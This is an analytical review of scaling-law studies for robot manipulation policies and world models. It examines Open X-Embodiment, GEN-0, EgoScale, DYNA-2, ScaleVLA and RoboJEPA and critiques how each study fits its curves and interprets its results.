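In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of over a million recordings from 22 robot embodiments. They wanted to know whether a policy for one robot improves when it is also trained on data from other robots. The collection was still growing when they trained their models, so the experiments used data from only nine kinds of robot arm. They ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

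Pooling data from different robots helped most where data were scarce. For robots with small datasets, RT-1-X, a policy with 35 million parameters, had an average success rate 50% higher than the same network trained on each robot's data alone. For robots with large datasets, RT-1-X did worse than the single-dataset version. Its success rate on Google's robot was 73%, compared with 92% for the single-dataset version. On the Bridge dataset, recorded with an arm called WidowX, RT-1-X scored 27% in both test laboratories, while the single-dataset version scored 40% in one and 30% in the other.

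O'Neill and colleagues concluded that RT-1-X was too small to absorb such varied data. RT-2-X, a vision-language-action model with 55 billion parameters, scored 91% on Google's robot and 50% and 30% in two Bridge settings. They reported that it outperformed the single-dataset policies, but it was clearly better in one setting, equal in another and one point behind in the third. RT-2-X had also learned from web images and text, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage over RT-1-X.

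A cleaner comparison tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared in the WidowX recordings but not in its own. RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8% of trials, compared with 27.3% for a model of the same size trained without the other robots' data. Removing Bridge, the dataset of WidowX recordings, cut RT-2-X's rate to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from that dataset. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the pooled data made almost no difference (61% with it and 62% without). Size also mattered on the transferred tasks, where a version with 5 billion parameters succeeded in 14.5% of trials. Adding a short history of camera images raised the smaller model's rate to 44.4%, but training it without the web data reduced the rate to zero.

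O'Neill and colleagues compared two sizes of RT-2-X and removed one dataset, but they didn't train on a series of data sizes or fit a formula, so their results don't establish a scaling law. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2025) reports that pretrained policies needed three to five times less task data than policies trained from scratch, in blind trials where the testers did not know which policy was running. That is closer to a figure a laboratory could use for planning.

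### GEN-0 and its power law

A much larger study came from a company in November 2025. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation recorded in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks and measured how well they predicted the recorded actions. It fitted

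error = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of pretraining trajectories and D_c and α are fitted constants. This is the ordinary power law with no error floor. The company uses it to forecast the error on a clothes-handling task after a billion trajectories. But if the people in the recordings button a shirt in several equally good ways, some error will remain however much data the company collects.

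Generalist AI also ran blind trials on real robots. When it post-trained policies on only 5.6 hours of task data, those with more pretraining succeeded more often. Different people collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so overlap between the two datasets can't explain the gain. But the highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, still came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data.

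Model size seemed to limit how much data was useful. On a task withheld from pretraining, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition", but the results cover only three sizes, with none between 1 and 6 billion, so they can't show whether the change is sudden or gradual.

The company also says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, citing a comparison of eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods. Prediction error differed by only about 4% to 5% between the best and worst datasets in each of three groups of tasks. The ranking also depended on the measure. One mixture had the highest prediction error on practical applications but the best score on reverse KL divergence, which penalises a policy for producing actions far from the demonstrated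 one. The company suggests that models with this combination may suit later reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) better than further imitation.

The announcement's text doesn't give the sizes of the eight datasets, so it is hard to judge how much the amount of data contributed. It also omits the number of robot trials and the fitted values of α and D_c. Without α, nobody outside the company can calculate how much extra data would halve the error.

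### Human video as training data

Video of people working is much cheaper to collect than robot demonstrations. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the wearer's wrist and finger positions and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand, so the model could learn to predict actions from recordings with no robot in them.

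They pretrained on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured prediction error on held-out human video. The fit was

error = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

with an R² of 0.998. This is a log-linear law, in which each doubling of the data removes the same amount of error, about 0.002, instead of the same proportion. The paper defines D as hours, but the error would then become negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The constants make sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the measured range and reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the straight line must bend somewhere before that.

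The choice of curve hardly matters within the measured range. A power law through the two endpoints differs from the log-linear formula by less than 3% at 4,000 hours, but at a million hours it predicts an error of 0.008 rather than 0.003. *Motus2* (2026) also found a roughly log-linear trend using stereo human video, but the largest of its four datasets was again 20,000 hours, so it can't show which curve holds at larger scales.

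Zheng and colleagues post-trained each model on five difficult tasks for a two-handed robot, such as unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 robot demonstrations. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, which is strong evidence that the video helped the robot. The researchers saw "no evidence of diminishing returns", but that is true only per doubling of the video. In their formula, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces the error by no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

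They also reported that validation loss closely tracked robot performance and treated it as a meaningful indicator of control. Data size alone could produce that correlation, because each of the five models had a different amount of data and both measures improved as the data grew. A better test would compare models with the same data but different losses, such as early and late checkpoints of the smaller models, whose loss levelled off or rose late in training. When Cowling compared policies with equal numbers of demonstrations, action error did not reliably predict success.

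The type of action label mattered as well as the number of hours of video. Models that learned only wrist movements did poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. Models that learned fingertip positions did better on some tasks but were less consistent than those that learned joint angles. The value of an hour of video as training data therefore depends on what researchers can extract from it.

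### A million hours

Dyna Robotics (2026) extended the range fifty-fold with DYNA-2, a model trained on a million hours of human video. DYNA-2 learns to predict future video and actions, but it doesn't need to generate video to control a robot. According to gmagazine's summary of the company's technical report, each of Dyna's larger datasets contained all of the smaller ones and kept the same proportion of data from each source. The fixed proportions prevent changes in the mix of sources from distorting the curve, though a larger sample of human activity will usually include more places and objects.

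| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings | Mean score on 14 robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% |

The two error columns come from models that had never trained on robot data. For the scores, Dyna post-trained each model on at most 10 hours of robot data per task.

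The fitted exponent for human recordings was −0.018, so 1,000 times the data reduces the error by about 12%. If that trend held, halving the error would take about 20 quadrillion times the data. Much of this error may be impossible to remove with more data, because a person holding a cup might drink from it or put it down, and a model can't always tell which from the video. In that case, the exponent would be a poor measure of what the model has learned. For robot recordings, the exponent was −0.071. Most of that improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, so a single power law describes it only roughly.

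The robot scores seem to improve much faster than the errors, partly because of the choice of measure. When a score rises from 20% to 53%, the shortfall from a perfect score falls from 80 points to 47, or by about 41%. As a power law, this decline has an exponent of about −0.08, close to the exponent for robot recordings.

The evidence that performance keeps improving beyond 100,000 hours of video is much weaker than Dyna Robotics' headline average suggests. The company says that performance improves smoothly "without hitting plateaus", but one task accounts for most of the gain between 100,000 and a million hours. The score for turning a key in a lockbox, a result discussed in topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, was 0% up to 100,000 hours and 90% at a million. If all 14 tasks count equally, that task adds more than 6 of the 8 points gained, and the average for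 the other 13 would have risen only from about 48% to 50%. The million-hour model was best on 9 of the 14 tasks.

Error on human recordings can be a bad guide to which data to add. In a separate experiment, Dyna trained on a fixed 50,000 hours of video with action labels and added up to 50,000 hours without them. Error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while error on human recordings rose by about 4%. The benefit was smaller when the starting dataset was larger. With 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced the robot error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

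Tests in the company's own building could also hide differences between models. DYNA-2 and its predecessor both met production standards there almost every time. At customer sites new to both models, DYNA-2 met the standards 87% of the time and its predecessor 46%, according to operators who had not developed the models.

### Larger models or more data

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a policy pretrained on over 100,000 hours of data, benefited more from additional data than from additional parameters. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported large gains from a much bigger model without any extra robot data. They connected frozen vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters to the same kind of action network and trained only the action network on robot demonstrations.

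The largest backbone had the highest average on every simulated benchmark. On one set of tabletop tasks, it reached 87.8% success with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter backbone reached 85.6% with 50. Toyota obtained a similar reduction in demonstrations by pretraining on robot data. A real robot plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials with the largest backbone and in 4 of 10 with a small one. The Wilson intervals are 60% to 98% and 17% to 69%, so the real-world advantage could range from negligible to very large.

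However, the results don't show a steady benefit from adding parameters. In simulated kitchens, with 100 demonstrations per task, every backbone from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters succeeded in 43% to 46% of trials. The largest backbone, with more than 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 54.9%. On a benchmark that changed the objects and surroundings, Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.8%, below the 29.3% of its 2-billion-parameter model, and the largest backbone scored 45.1%.

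The 552-billion-parameter backbone was a DeepSeek model, while the smaller ones came from the Qwen and Cosmos families. The DeepSeek model was trained differently and has a different architecture, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. The gain from 32 to 552 billion parameters could therefore be due to better training on images and text as much as to size. Yu and colleagues give good evidence that a stronger backbone can help when robot data are limited, but one can't estimate an exponent for model size from their comparison. Their result is also consistent with Xiaomi's finding, since a developer can take a better backbone from a language-model company and still gain from collecting more robot data.

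### The shape of the curve

The way a model represents images can also change its scaling curve. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found power laws like those in language modelling, but the coefficients changed with the task, the architecture and the tokenizer, which converts images into the units that a model predicts. In *RoboJEPA*, published in October 2026, models improved predictably with one version of the encoder, which turns camera images into numerical features, but not with the previous version.

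RoboJEPA is a world model, so it predicts the results of actions but doesn't choose them. To control a robot, a planning program tries many possible action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The researchers trained their models on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, then took the lowest error at each level of computing power, C. The curve with a changing exponent, which best forecast the two largest models, was

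error = E + A · C^(α − γ · ln C)

Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

ln(error − E) = ln(A) + α · ln(C) − γ · (ln C)²

which is a parabola on logarithmic axes instead of a straight line. Its slope at any point is α − 2γ · ln C. For recordings of a real robot arm, α was 1.91 and γ was 0.0231, so the slope was about −0.22 at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and −0.43 at 10²². The error above the floor fell faster as computing power grew. The formula can't hold at every scale, because below about 10¹⁸ operations it would have the error rise with more computing power.

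The steepening curve has a higher error floor than the ordinary power law. On the real-robot recordings, the floor was 0.218 with the changing exponent and 0.182 with the constant one. In simulation, the floors were 0.171 and 0.075. The ordinary power law therefore leaves much more room for improvement, even though both curves forecast the larger models well. On the real-robot recordings, their average forecasting errors were 0.0006 and 0.0020, both less than 1% of the total error. The researchers concluded that their models were close to the limit of their dataset and would need more, and more varied, robot data to improve much further.

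The researchers also used the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose among the four formulas, so those models were not a fully independent test of the chosen formula. Forecasting the results of a still larger model before training it would be a better test.

They also ran more than 50,000 trials, in simulation and on real robots, to test whether lower prediction error led to better control. For simple reaching movements in simulation, performance rose predictably with computing power. When the arm had to go around an obstacle, the trend was weak, and a model with 300 million parameters outperformed one with 1 billion. The researchers had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead using their own outputs. When they increased this to ten steps and added sharper images, performance on the obstacle task followed computing power much more closely.

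On a real robot arm, increasing the model from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the success rate from 60% to 67% for grasping, from 30% to 50% for lifting, and from 21% to 27% for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. But on that last task, the average score for partial progress fell from 49% to 42%.
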